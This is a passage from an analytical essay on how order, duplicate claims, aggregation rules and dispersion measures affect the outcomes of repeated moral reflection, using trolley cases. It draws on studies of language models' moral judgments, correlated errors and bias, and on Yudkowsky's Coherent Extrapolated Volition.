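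For moral cases, what counts as a near-copy can be part of the dispute. Someone who thinks all that matters is whether a person is used will group pushing the man off the bridge with dropping him through a trap door, while someone who thinks physical contact matters will list them separately. Suppose the reasoner objects to both, and B is now the claim that if you may divert the trolley, you may do either. She gives up both objections in a third of the orders if the two cases are grouped, but in only a sixth if they are listed separately.

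The reasoner could leave the grouping to someone else, but that person would also need a view about which differences matter. She would probably do better to group the cases herself before she sees any results, and then try a grouping that a critic would prefer. If her endpoints change, the grouping is another choice that affects them, and she should report it. Grouping makes the endpoints less arbitrary by removing the influence of accidental copies, but it can't settle which moral differences are important.

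### Balancing the orders

A reasoner who uses balanced orders can see whether the order affects her endpoint. This reveals arbitrariness as long as she reports all the endpoints, but it doesn't settle how to combine them. She can try all six orders of three claims, but ten claims have more than 3.6 million orders, so she has to choose a sample.

One common shortcut is rotation, which moves the first item to the end of the list before each new run. In New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, the order of candidates rotated by precinct. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, candidates in almost 90% of contests received a larger share of the vote when listed first than in any other position. In almost 10% of the contests with this effect, the advantage of being first exceeded the winner's margin of victory.

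Rotation gives each item every position equally often, but it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. Suppose the reasoner rotates the list A, B, C1, C2, C3, where the last three are versions of C, through all five starting points. She drops B in three runs, and A and C in one each, because A comes before B in four of the five. Across all 120 orders, she drops A as often as B. If A and B had been swapped in the original list, she would have dropped A three times instead.

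*The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects*, an earlier version of Meredith and Salant's study, found that neighbours matter in elections too, with candidates doing worse when listed immediately after stronger ones. It suggested using more sophisticated rotation. A large enough random sample of orders would also avoid the problem.

### Going back to earlier questions

Re-asking is the only one of these procedures that lets later questions change earlier answers. Gold and List's model doesn't cover it, because each claim comes up only once. Re-asking would also be useless under List's rule, because the reasoner's earlier verdicts would constrain her again.

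Gold and List mention another rule, under which she accepts the newest claim and revises the earlier ones. This lets her change her mind, but she may go round in circles forever. Suppose she accepts A and B, then meets C and drops A, the older of the two. When A comes up again, she accepts it and drops B. When B comes up again, she accepts it and drops C. Her endpoint then depends on when she stops.

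To break the cycle, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on which claim she considered last, such as discovering that she never trusted B much. Asking the questions again reduces arbitrariness if it leads her to such a reason. The order can be random or fixed, since the benefit comes from the chance to reconsider.

### A reasoned sequence

Slavny, Spiekermann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Directed Reflective Equilibrium* that some orders are better than others. If they are right, shuffling is a poor choice. Their method sorts hypothetical cases by function and offers guidance on how to order them. Cases can represent moral considerations in a simplified setting, where a philosopher can add or remove complications. They can also elicit an intuition that the philosopher uses in an argument, for example to support a principle.

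This suggests a reason to prefer some orders. A reasoner might first compare two cases that differ only in whether the killer touches the victim, and consider the full trolley problem only after she knows what she thinks about touch. A random order could give her the complicated case first, before she can tell which feature she is reacting to. If the planned sequence helps her judge better, the shuffle discards useful information, which is the drawback Stone attributes to lotteries.

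An earlier abstract of the paper, by Spiekermann, Axelsen and colleagues, claims that ordinary reflective equilibrium lacks the resources to determine what we should change when our intuitions and principles conflict, and presents the directed version as a way to overcome this. The published abstract claims only that the directed approach improves on the ordinary one "in various ways". The weaker claim is easier to accept, because a good order for looking at cases doesn't automatically determine which judgment to give up.

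List's rule would settle this for her, because it always protects the claims that come first. List finds the rule most plausible when earlier claims deserve priority for some reason other than timing. But different priorities favor different moral views. If the reasoner considers A and C, her verdicts on the two acts, before B, the principle that connects them, she always drops B and agrees with Kamm. If she starts with B because she distrusts reactions to particular cases, she always keeps it, and then either approves of pushing or forbids diverting.

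A sequence therefore reduces arbitrariness only if she has a reason for it that doesn't depend on the endpoint she wants. She can check this by asking whether she would still recommend the sequence if it led to the opposite view. If not, it works like alphabetical order, giving her a stable answer but hiding the alternatives. Often she will have good reasons for only part of a sequence, such as taking simple cases before complicated ones, and she can then keep that part and shuffle the rest.

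### Considering all the claims at once

She could also wait to decide until she has all the claims in front of her. As in the first computer model, this removes the effect of order but not of ties or weights. If she trusts A, B and C equally, she has only replaced a random order with a random choice among three equally good repairs.

Duplicates can distort the result even more if she tries to keep as many claims as possible. With three versions of C on the list, she loses one claim by dropping A or B but three by dropping C. She therefore never drops C, although she would drop it in 10% of random orders. *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents* (2024) proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium that aims to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Any such method needs protection against counting the same constraint several times.

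It is also unclear whether larger sets of beliefs have a single best arrangement. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) discusses language models that improve by making their answers more coherent, without new labelled examples. It argues that what a model learned in its original training rules out most coherent but false positions, but leaves open whether this determines a unique best equilibrium.

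People can't hold dozens of claims in mind at once, and they have to read them in some order. But they can at least read everything before committing to any verdict, which seemed to help the language models in the Google DeepMind experiment.

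## What can be learned from running many reflective paths?

A person who runs many reflective paths can learn which endpoints she could reach, how often she would reach each one, and which choices lead to them, but not which endpoint is correct. Even if every path reaches the same endpoint, they may all contain the same mistake. If the paths reach different endpoints, combining them is difficult, because a majority vote on each of the three trolley claims brings back the contradiction she started with.

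### A protocol for repeated reflection

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the starting judgments and the questions she wants to answer, and keep them the same on every path.
2. Choose what to vary. This could be the order of the claims, their wording, the choices at ties, the background theories or, if software does the reflecting, the language model.
3. Follow each path until a full pass through the claims changes nothing.
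4. Group the endpoints that give the same answers.
5. Report the share of paths that reach each group.

The shares of paths leading to each endpoint mean little without a record of what varied. Suppose she considers the three trolley claims in all six orders, with no background theories, and two paths lead to each endpoint. Now suppose she goes through the six orders three times, accepting the using theory the first time, the evolved-reaction theory the second time and the fair-cost theory the third, and six of the 18 paths lead to each endpoint. Each endpoint has a one-third share in both experiments, but the variation comes entirely from the order in the first and from the theory in the second. She probably considers the order irrelevant and the theories highly relevant, so only the first result shows that her endpoint is arbitrary. If she varies both the order and the theory, she should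 report the shares for each theory separately.

In the fourth step, software that groups endpoints by the similarity of their text could easily put "you may divert the trolley but not push the man" together with "you may divert the trolley and also push the man", because the wording is nearly the same. A dispute about whether language models all give the same answers provides evidence of this risk. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models' responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor involving time, and concluded that they were strikingly alike. It used a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. It is safer to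 ask the same questions at the end of every path (may you divert? may you push?) and group the endpoints by the answers.

The shares also depend on the list of claims, since near-copies of a claim make some endpoints more common. A share of 45% therefore means that 45% of paths drawn in this way reach the endpoint, not that the endpoint has a 45% chance of being correct.

### How many paths are enough?

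If a fraction *p* of all paths reach an endpoint, the chance that *n* independent random paths all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of paths reach the endpoint, running 59 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

| Share of paths that reach the endpoint | Paths needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| One third | 8 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
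| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on how many paths are possible. Even if a list of claims has millions of possible orders, 59 random ones give a 95% chance of finding an endpoint that 5% of the orders lead to. But the numbers apply only when she is looking for one particular endpoint. If there are four endpoints that 5% of the orders each lead to, 59 paths have only an 82% chance of finding all four.

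Estimating the share of paths that reach an endpoint takes more paths than discovering that the endpoint exists. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of paths. For a share of one third, 59 paths give a margin of plus or minus 12 percentage points. About 340 paths reduce it to five points, and halving that would take four times as many.

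Nobody will reflect on the trolley problem 340 times, but a few paths can still be informative. If three endpoints were equally likely, five independent paths would all reach the same one only about 1% of the time. However, people remember their earlier paths, so the paths aren't independent, which makes the full protocol better suited to software.

### What language models have done so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published language-model system that starts from a fixed set of moral judgments, runs many reflections to completion and reports the share that reach each endpoint. People have used the components of such a system for related purposes.

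In the closest experiment, Stroganov (2026, *When LLMs Modify Themselves*) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it and continued or declared itself finished. The model was given no goal in some runs and told to make itself happier or better in others. Each model did three runs of each kind, for 54 in total.

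Stroganov compared the values mentioned in the final prompts, dividing the number two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for prompts from the same model and 0.48 for prompts from different models. So endpoints from the same model varied considerably, though less than endpoints from different models. The task differed from moral reflection, because the models had no starting judgments and no conflicts to resolve. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often each endpoint occurs. An endpoint that a third of runs reach would be missing from three runs about 30% of the time.

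The experiment does show that following a path to its end can be difficult. The models declared themselves finished in only 31 of the 54 runs. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine, and when Stroganov extended another of its runs to 101 versions, it still hadn't stopped. Its revisions seem to have been cosmetic, since a judge blindly comparing answers written under successive versions of its prompt had no stable preference in any of 20 cases. In one of its attempts to become happier, Gemini-3 Pro cycled through personas called the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, each of which criticized the one before. So a path should count as finished when the answers stop changing, regardless of whether the prompt's wording is still changing or the model has declared itself finished. Paths that never settle should be counted as a separate group, since leaving them out would make the remaining endpoints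 look more common than they are.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied what happens within a single path by having three models reason about everyday moral scenarios in four steps. The dominant ethical theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, for example from duties to consequences. Only about one path in six kept the same dominant theory throughout. This suggests that a path could branch in many places, but Huang and colleagues didn't repeat reflections from the same starting judgments to see where they ended.

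### Mapping the choices

A researcher can list the choices that separate reflective paths instead of sampling the paths, as statisticians do in multiverse analysis. Two analysts with the same data and question may reach different conclusions because one excludes outliers and the other doesn't, or because they adjust for different variables. Each choice is defensible, and a reader who sees only one analysis can't tell how much the result depends on it. To show this, a multiverse analyst lists the reasonable options at every decision, runs the combinations and reports how the conclusion changes. Five decisions with three options each make 243 analyses. If 230 find an effect, the choices hardly matter, but if only 120 do, the analyst can look for the decision that changes the result.

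*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to open-ended questions. The system, built at MIT and the University of Washington, presents a question as a tree of decisions. For "Should we fear death?", the first decision might be how to approach the question, for example by asking whether death deprives us of something valuable or by starting from the experience of facing mortality. Each option comes with a hidden instruction for developing the argument and leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer. The trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers.

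Three AI agents build the tree, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first generates it and the second tests it against six requirements:

- Each hidden instruction is clear enough that two reasonable people who followed it would end up in roughly the same place.
- Each option tells the user everything that its instruction assumes.
- The options at a decision are different from one another.
- No option contradicts the choices that led to it.
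- No reasonable option is missing.
- Each question follows naturally from the one before.

The third agent repairs whatever fails, for example by adding a missing option. Repairs can cause new failures. Making a vague instruction more precise may add assumptions that the user did not agree to when she chose the option.

Ye and colleagues tuned the system with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, one for each field in which they tested it. After tuning, the automated checks matched the experts' verdicts on 91% of new test cases. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with only one expert per field. Another philosopher might think that different options were missing, or that the tree should begin with a different question.

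### What the 15 participants did

Fifteen students tried the system, five in each field. Each philosophy student chose a question, discussed it with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. They then explored a tree for the same question and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, deciding there is no difference between being identical and being indistinguishable. Two changed a definition or a conclusion, one reorganized the essay around different readings of the question, and one added open questions at the end.

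The alignment participants considered how an AI assistant should respond to a controversial request. They first ranked four responses and described an ideal one, then marked paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Two changed their ideal response, and the other three kept theirs but added to it. After seeing more of the options, three became more confident and two became less confident, one of whom explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident". Four of the five poetry participants said they had learned something from the tree, and none of the five said so about ChatGPT.

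The study is small, and every participant used the tree second. The philosophy students might have revised their essays just as much after a walk or another 20 minutes with ChatGPT. The study is better evidence that people can use such a tree than that the tree caused the changes.

The system also leaves out two parts of reflective equilibrium. The tree removes any option that contradicts an earlier choice, so the user never has to resolve a conflict. She can go back and choose differently, but nothing in the tree prompts her to. The tree also presents its questions in one planned order, so she can't see whether a different order would have led her to a different conclusion.

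### Sampling and mapping answer different questions

A sample of paths shows how common each endpoint is, while a map shows which choices lead to each one. A map with 140 answers doesn't show that they are all equally likely, or that people would reach most of them. The number of answers on one side of a decision depends partly on how finely the system has divided the options there.

To apply Scanlon's test, a reasoner needs a map of the paths, because she has to know where two of them split before she can judge which choice was better. One of the alignment participants did something similar when they noticed that a single early assumption had spoiled every answer that followed from it. A list of the share of paths that reached each answer would have shown that many of the answers were bad, but not why.

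But a map of every path quickly becomes too large to examine. Ten decisions with three options each produce 59,049 paths. It may be more practical to sample some paths, pick two with different endpoints, and look for where they split. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models reach their answers, suggests a way to find that point. It takes part of a model's written reasoning, has the model complete it many times, and counts how often the model reaches the original answer. Applied to the simple trolley reasoner, this method would show that the chance of reaching a given endpoint starts at one third, rises to one half after she accepts the first of its two claims, and reaches one after she accepts the second. The result is therefore fixed before she gets to the third claim and notices the conflict.

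Sampling can also miss the best argument, which may lie on a rare path. A sample of people's reflections on the trolley problem from before 2008 might not have included Thomson's argument against diverting the trolley.

### Why agreement among paths can mislead

If someone draws 59 paths and all of them reach the same endpoint, she can be fairly confident that any other endpoint has a share below 5% among paths drawn that way. The agreement doesn't show that the endpoint is right, because the paths may share a source of error. A woman who got a starting judgment from a charming uncle will carry it into every path she takes, and 59 runs of one language model all depend on the same training.

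Using several models helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

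In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, a panel of *k* judges is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time,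 whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right almost always.

Choosing models from different families may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 models to infer whether each model treated a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

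Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence or because they share a bias. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, they both accept *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*) of them. With *p* at 10%, independent models would both accept 1% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 4.2%, and at 0.26 they both accept 3.3%. Making the models more accurate can therefore help more than making them slightly less correlated.

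Moral questions lack the answer keys that these questions had, so researchers can only measure how similar the models' moral judgments are. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to people and to three leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, compared with 88% for two people. The difference was larger for the reasons behind the verdicts. When asked which moral principles explained why an everyday action was wrong, the models made choices that overlapped by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.42 for people.

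Similar training is a simpler explanation for the models' resemblance than that they are all correct. Either way, a researcher who replaces human reflection with several language models will probably find a narrower range of principles than people would produce. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be even more alike if models' errors keep becoming more similar as their accuracy improves.

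Disagreement among paths is easier to interpret than agreement. If two paths from the same starting judgments lead to opposite verdicts, those judgments and the method together didn't settle the matter.

### Why a majority vote brings back the contradiction

Someone who has run many paths will usually want one answer at the end. The obvious way to get it is to let the paths vote on each claim. In the trolley example, this fails immediately:

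| Endpoint | A: you may divert | B: if you may divert, you may push | C: you may not push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drops B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drops A | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Each claim survives on two thirds of the paths, so a majority vote across the paths accepts all three. This brings back the contradiction that every path had removed. The three-person government had the same problem when it voted for higher spending and against the taxes to pay for it.

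Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules for combining several people's consistent judgments into one set. They required a rule to work for any consistent views people might hold, count everyone equally, and decide every claim in the same way, based only on people's verdicts on that claim. When the claims are logically connected, no rule that meets these conditions always gives a complete and consistent result. List and Pettit were writing about groups, but the proof also applies when the sets of judgments come from one person's paths.

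She could avoid the contradiction by putting only two claims to a vote among the paths and deducing the third. But the result depends on which two. If she chooses A and B, she concludes that she may push the man. If she chooses A and C, she concludes that she may divert the trolley but not push him. If she chooses B and C, she concludes that she may do neither. These are the three endpoints she started with, so the choice of claims now determines the endpoint, as the order did before.

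### Other ways to merge endpoints

Suppose a different procedure produces ten paths. Four drop C, three drop B and three drop A. She could keep only what all the paths share, choose the endpoint closest to the others, or choose the endpoint that scores best by some standard.

| Way of merging | Result for these ten paths | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what every path accepts | No verdict on either act | Seven of the ten paths permit diverting |
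| Choose the most central endpoint | She may divert and push | Six of the ten paths forbid pushing |
| Choose the highest-scoring endpoint | Depends on the score; if she penalizes dropping claims she trusts and trusts B least, she may divert but not push | Someone had to choose the standards, and another endpoint may have scored almost as well |

If each path is consistent, the claims that every path accepts can't contradict one another, since they all appear together on each path. But a single unusual path can remove a claim, so running more paths may leave fewer claims. A softer rule is to keep claims that a large majority of paths accept. With three claims that can't all be true, any threshold above two thirds prevents all three from being kept. If more than two thirds of the paths accepted each claim, fewer than one third would reject each one, so at least one path would accept all three,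 which no consistent path can do. With five such claims, the threshold has to be above 80%.

The result can be consistent without being sensible. In the ten-path example, A and B each have 70% support and C has 60%, so the two-thirds rule keeps only A and B. Together they imply that she may push the man, a conclusion that only four of the ten paths reached.

The most central endpoint is the one that differs from the others on the fewest claims, on average. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes related methods, called belief merging, which look for a consistent compromise that changes the original positions as little as possible. How much a position changes depends on how one counts. If she counts claims, adding two near-copies of C to the list would make the most central endpoint in the example the least central, even if the paths stayed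 the same.

If language models follow the different paths, they can also discuss their conclusions with each other, but the discussion can lead them to new ones. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that when identical models discussed moral dilemmas, they shifted towards utilitarian judgments. The models didn't differ in training, so the discussion caused the shift. A person who merges her paths this way has therefore added another path. She could also average the verdicts. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several models' moral ratings into a consensus that gives more reliable models more weight, but acknowledges that what makes one moral consensus better than another is an open question.

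A reasoner can also choose the highest-scoring endpoint instead of counting the paths as votes. The paths then serve as a search for good positions, and it doesn't matter how many of them reach the best one. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more than the majority vote got right. Someone who could recognize the right answer would have gained a lot from asking them all. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no way of selecting among models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. Likewise, a reasoner can't choose a position that none of her paths reached.

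Within that limit, running many paths can reduce arbitrariness. The simulated reasoners who changed one sentence at a time often got stuck at positions that were worse by their own standards. If each path had an independent one-in-three chance of reaching the best position, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of eight paths reached it. A reasoner who accepts the scoring standards then has a reason for her endpoint that doesn't depend on where any single path happened to stop.

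She still has to choose the weights, and in the example based on Thomson's article, that choice determined the verdict on diverting the trolley. Under one set of weights, the scores of the two consistent positions there differed by less than 0.01. When scores are that close, she should also report the runner-up.

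## Does the spread of endpoints measure moral indeterminacy?

The spread of endpoints does not measure moral indeterminacy on its own. A person's endpoints may differ because her values leave a question open, because she stopped thinking too soon, because her procedure is erratic, or because someone deliberately varied what she considered. Dispersion, the measure of how much her endpoints differ, can be the same in all four cases. Further runs of the procedure can rule out some of these explanations. If her endpoints still differ, that may show that her values don't supply an answer, but it doesn't follow that morality has none.

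### Four measures and a duplicated claim

The simple reasoner can consider her three trolley claims in six orders, and two orders lead to each of her three endpoints. There are at least four ways to describe how much those endpoints differ:

- Number of endpoints: 3.
- Entropy: how hard it is to predict the endpoint of a random path. If *p* is the share of paths that reach an endpoint, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the endpoints. It is 0 bits if every path ends in the same place and 1 bit if there are two equally common endpoints. Here it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.
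- Average disagreement: the share of claims on which two randomly chosen paths differ. Two paths reach the same endpoint a third of the time. Otherwise they differ on two of the three claims, so the average is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.
- Claim-by-claim shares: the share of paths that accept each claim. It is two thirds for A, for B and for C.

Now suppose her list contains three near-identical versions of C, each about a different bridge. As before, a random order leads her to drop C 10% of the time, and A and B 45% of the time each.

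| Measure | One version of C | Three versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| Number of endpoints | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy | 1.58 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Average disagreement (counting C once) | 44% | 39% |
| Paths that accept A | 67% | 55% |
| Paths that accept B | 67% | 55% |
| Paths that accept C | 67% | 90% |

Anyone who used entropy to measure indeterminacy would conclude that her values had become clearer, although she had only thought of two more bridges. Grouping the copies restores the original figures. The number of endpoints doesn't change, but counting them gives an endpoint that one path in a thousand reaches as much weight as one that half the paths reach.

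Dispersion also depends on how many answers are available. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which 19 configurations of language models answered questions about healthcare decisions, ten times for each version of a scenario. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time. The lower figures on seven-point scales partly reflect the larger number of possible answers, not necessarily greater uncertainty.

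Claim-by-claim shares are often the most useful measure because they show which claims the endpoints disagree on. Suppose the reasoner finds the using theory and the evolved-reaction theory equally credible. She has two endpoints, with an entropy of 1 bit and an average disagreement of one third. If she instead finds the using theory and the fair-cost theory equally credible, both numbers are the same. But every path permits diverting the trolley in the first case, while every path forbids pushing the man in the second. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to divert the trolley.

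The shares leave out the connections between claims, which is how the majority vote brought back the contradiction. She should therefore report the endpoints as well.

### Four sources of dispersion

Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference between ignorance and indeterminacy with a conversation at a party. You told Mary something about voting for her, and now you prefer another candidate. If you can't remember whether you promised, you are ignorant of a fact. But if you remember every word and still don't know whether you promised, because your words were ambiguous and you were somewhat drunk, there may be nothing more to find out.

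A reasoner's endpoints can differ for either of these reasons, and for two others:

- Her values settle no answer. She trusts A, B and C equally, and nothing else she believes favors one of them.
- She doesn't yet know what her values imply. A longer reflection would reveal an argument that decides the matter for her.
- Her procedure is noisy. She can start with the same judgments, consider the same claims in the same order and still end up somewhere else.
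- Someone varied the inputs, for example by giving her different background theories on different paths.

Only the first is indeterminacy, and an invented example shows how to separate it from the others. A program reflects on whether you may divert the trolley. It accepts either the using theory or the fair-cost theory, and it considers either diverting (Switch) or pushing (Push) first. It repeats each combination many times, first with a short reflection and then with a long one.

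| Invented data: runs that permit diverting | Short reflection | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Using theory, Switch first | 90% | 95% |
| Using theory, Push first | 60% | 95% |
| Fair-cost theory, Switch first | 40% | 5% |
| Fair-cost theory, Push first | 10% | 5% |
| All runs | 50% | 50% |

In each column, half of all runs end with diverting permitted, so the entropy is 1 bit. Someone who saw only the entropy would think the longer reflection had achieved nothing.

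The rest of the table shows that longer reflection greatly reduces noise and removes the order effect. Two runs with the same theory and the same order disagree 33% of the time on average after a short reflection, and about 10% of the time after a long one. Changing the order while keeping the theory fixed moves the share by 30 percentage points after a short reflection and by nothing after a long one, so the order effect came from stopping too soon. Changing the theory moves the share by 50 points after a short reflection and by 90 after a long one.

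Most of the remaining spread comes from the researcher's choice to vary the theories. This part reflects indeterminacy only if the reasoner has no better reason to accept one theory than the other. If she has independent grounds for the using theory, she can disregard the fair-cost runs and conclude that she may divert. The researcher can infer indeterminacy only by ruling out other explanations, and even then longer reflection might turn up a reason that settles the question.

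We can divide entropy in the same way. The total equals the average entropy within combinations plus a remainder from differences between them. In the invented example, the total is 1 bit for both reflections. The short reflection has 0.72 bits within combinations and 0.28 between them, while the long one has 0.29 within and 0.71 between.

Researchers who study language models use this formula but label its parts differently depending on what they vary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers who compare several models treat disagreement between the models as ignorance, while those who compare several interpretations of a question treat disagreement between the interpretations as ambiguity in the question. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) follows the second convention and treats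 variation within an interpretation as the model's own uncertainty. Dividing up a moral reasoner's entropy therefore won't show which part is indeterminacy unless someone has already worked out what each factor represents.

### What re-running and rewording have shown

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten models in 23 configurations, changing one factor at a time. Huang varied whether the question was about approving of an action or opposing it, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

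In the usual test, which only compares the two wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning looked worst, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. But 0.70 of that came from a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 from a preference for whichever answer came last, so very little of it concerned the dilemmas. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only 0.08 and would have passed. With neutral labels, however, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, the largest such bias of any configuration. A verdict that appears stable can therefore contain a bias that the usual test can't detect.

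Huang also found that a model's judgment can be measured separately from the effect of the question's format. When the models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their ratings were similar across equivalent versions of the question and mostly agreed with the decisions they described in their own words.

Noise can carry some information too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much four models' verdicts varied when the scenario stayed the same. Altering the input was more likely to flip the verdict in scenarios with more of this variation, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. This suggests that noise is greatest in close cases. However, the correlations are fairly weak, accounting for only 5% to 24% of the variation, and some of the models date from early 2025.

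### When dispersion misleads

Developers can reduce dispersion without improving anyone's judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to write better moral arguments, using the model itself as the judge. Reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios before training and in 6.6% afterwards.

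Training did not improve the model's moral judgment. In everyday disputes, the model sided with whoever told the story, regardless of which party that was, about 45% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Even without training, adding four arbitrary worked examples to the prompt reduced the order flips to 4.3%, and those examples seem unlikely to have settled any moral question.

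A model that always sides with the narrator will give the same verdict on every run if the same person tells the story, so the dispersion is zero even if the dispute has no right answer. The same is true of a student who has read only about the using theory and never encountered a rival to it.

Shared mistakes have the same effect, since identical wrong answers can have an entropy of zero, as *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes. One response is to also measure disagreement between models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining this with a single model's consistency outperformed using consistency alone, but warns that uncertainty can still look too small when the models have similar training.

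Dispersion can also be high when the answer is determinate. Children attempting a difficult multiplication may give many different answers, though only one answer is correct. A badly chosen question can have a similar effect. Suppose someone reflects many times on which charity to support and ends up with 20 different charities. She might still conclude each time that she may give to any of the 20. The dispersion disappears if she asks of each charity whether she may support it, which is probably what she needed to know.

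### Yudkowsky's reason to hold back

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using something like dispersion to decide when a powerful system should act. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI that would serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He described three problems with predicting those wishes:

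- Spread: the prediction is random, unknown or too hard to compute. There might be a 30% chance that you would want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle: the wishes contradict themselves. You would not want the banana if you got it and would complain if you didn't.
- Distance: your present self would find the wishes hard to understand or accept.

He called these measures "ad hoc" and expected to replace them. When humanity's future choices are hard to predict, his AI would keep options open and wait. If spread and muddle became too great, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

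Yudkowsky wanted spread and distance to weaken prohibitions much more slowly than instructions to act. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky's notion of spread combines ignorance with randomness. That is defensible for deciding whether to do something irreversible today, since both are reasons for caution. It is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because more thought can reduce ignorance but not randomness. More thought also doesn't always reduce spread. Yudkowsky points out that someone who becomes unsure what kind of person to be may then be unsure about millions of later decisions. On the other hand, someone undecided between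 Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably choose Australia if she were a nicer person.

The preference for "don't" is sensible for pushing the man, which only a third of the trolley paths permit, but more doubtful for diverting the trolley. Even though two thirds of the paths permit diverting, a cautious system might well decline in order to keep its options open, and five people would die. Holding back works best when waiting does little harm. It also offers no protection when every path shares the same mistake, although distance from present views might help if people today would find the shared conclusion incomprehensible.

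### What holds at every endpoint

Multiple endpoints could have a different use under supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, discusses a case from Miriam Schoenfield in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds. We could draw a precise line in many places. According to supervaluationists, a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false.

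If we treat the three trolley endpoints as the acceptable possibilities, none of A, B and C is settled. It is settled that one of the three claims is false, but not which one. It is also settled that if either act is wrong, pushing is, because no endpoint permits pushing while forbidding diverting. She could not have learned either of these things from an entropy of 1.58 bits or an average disagreement of 4/9.

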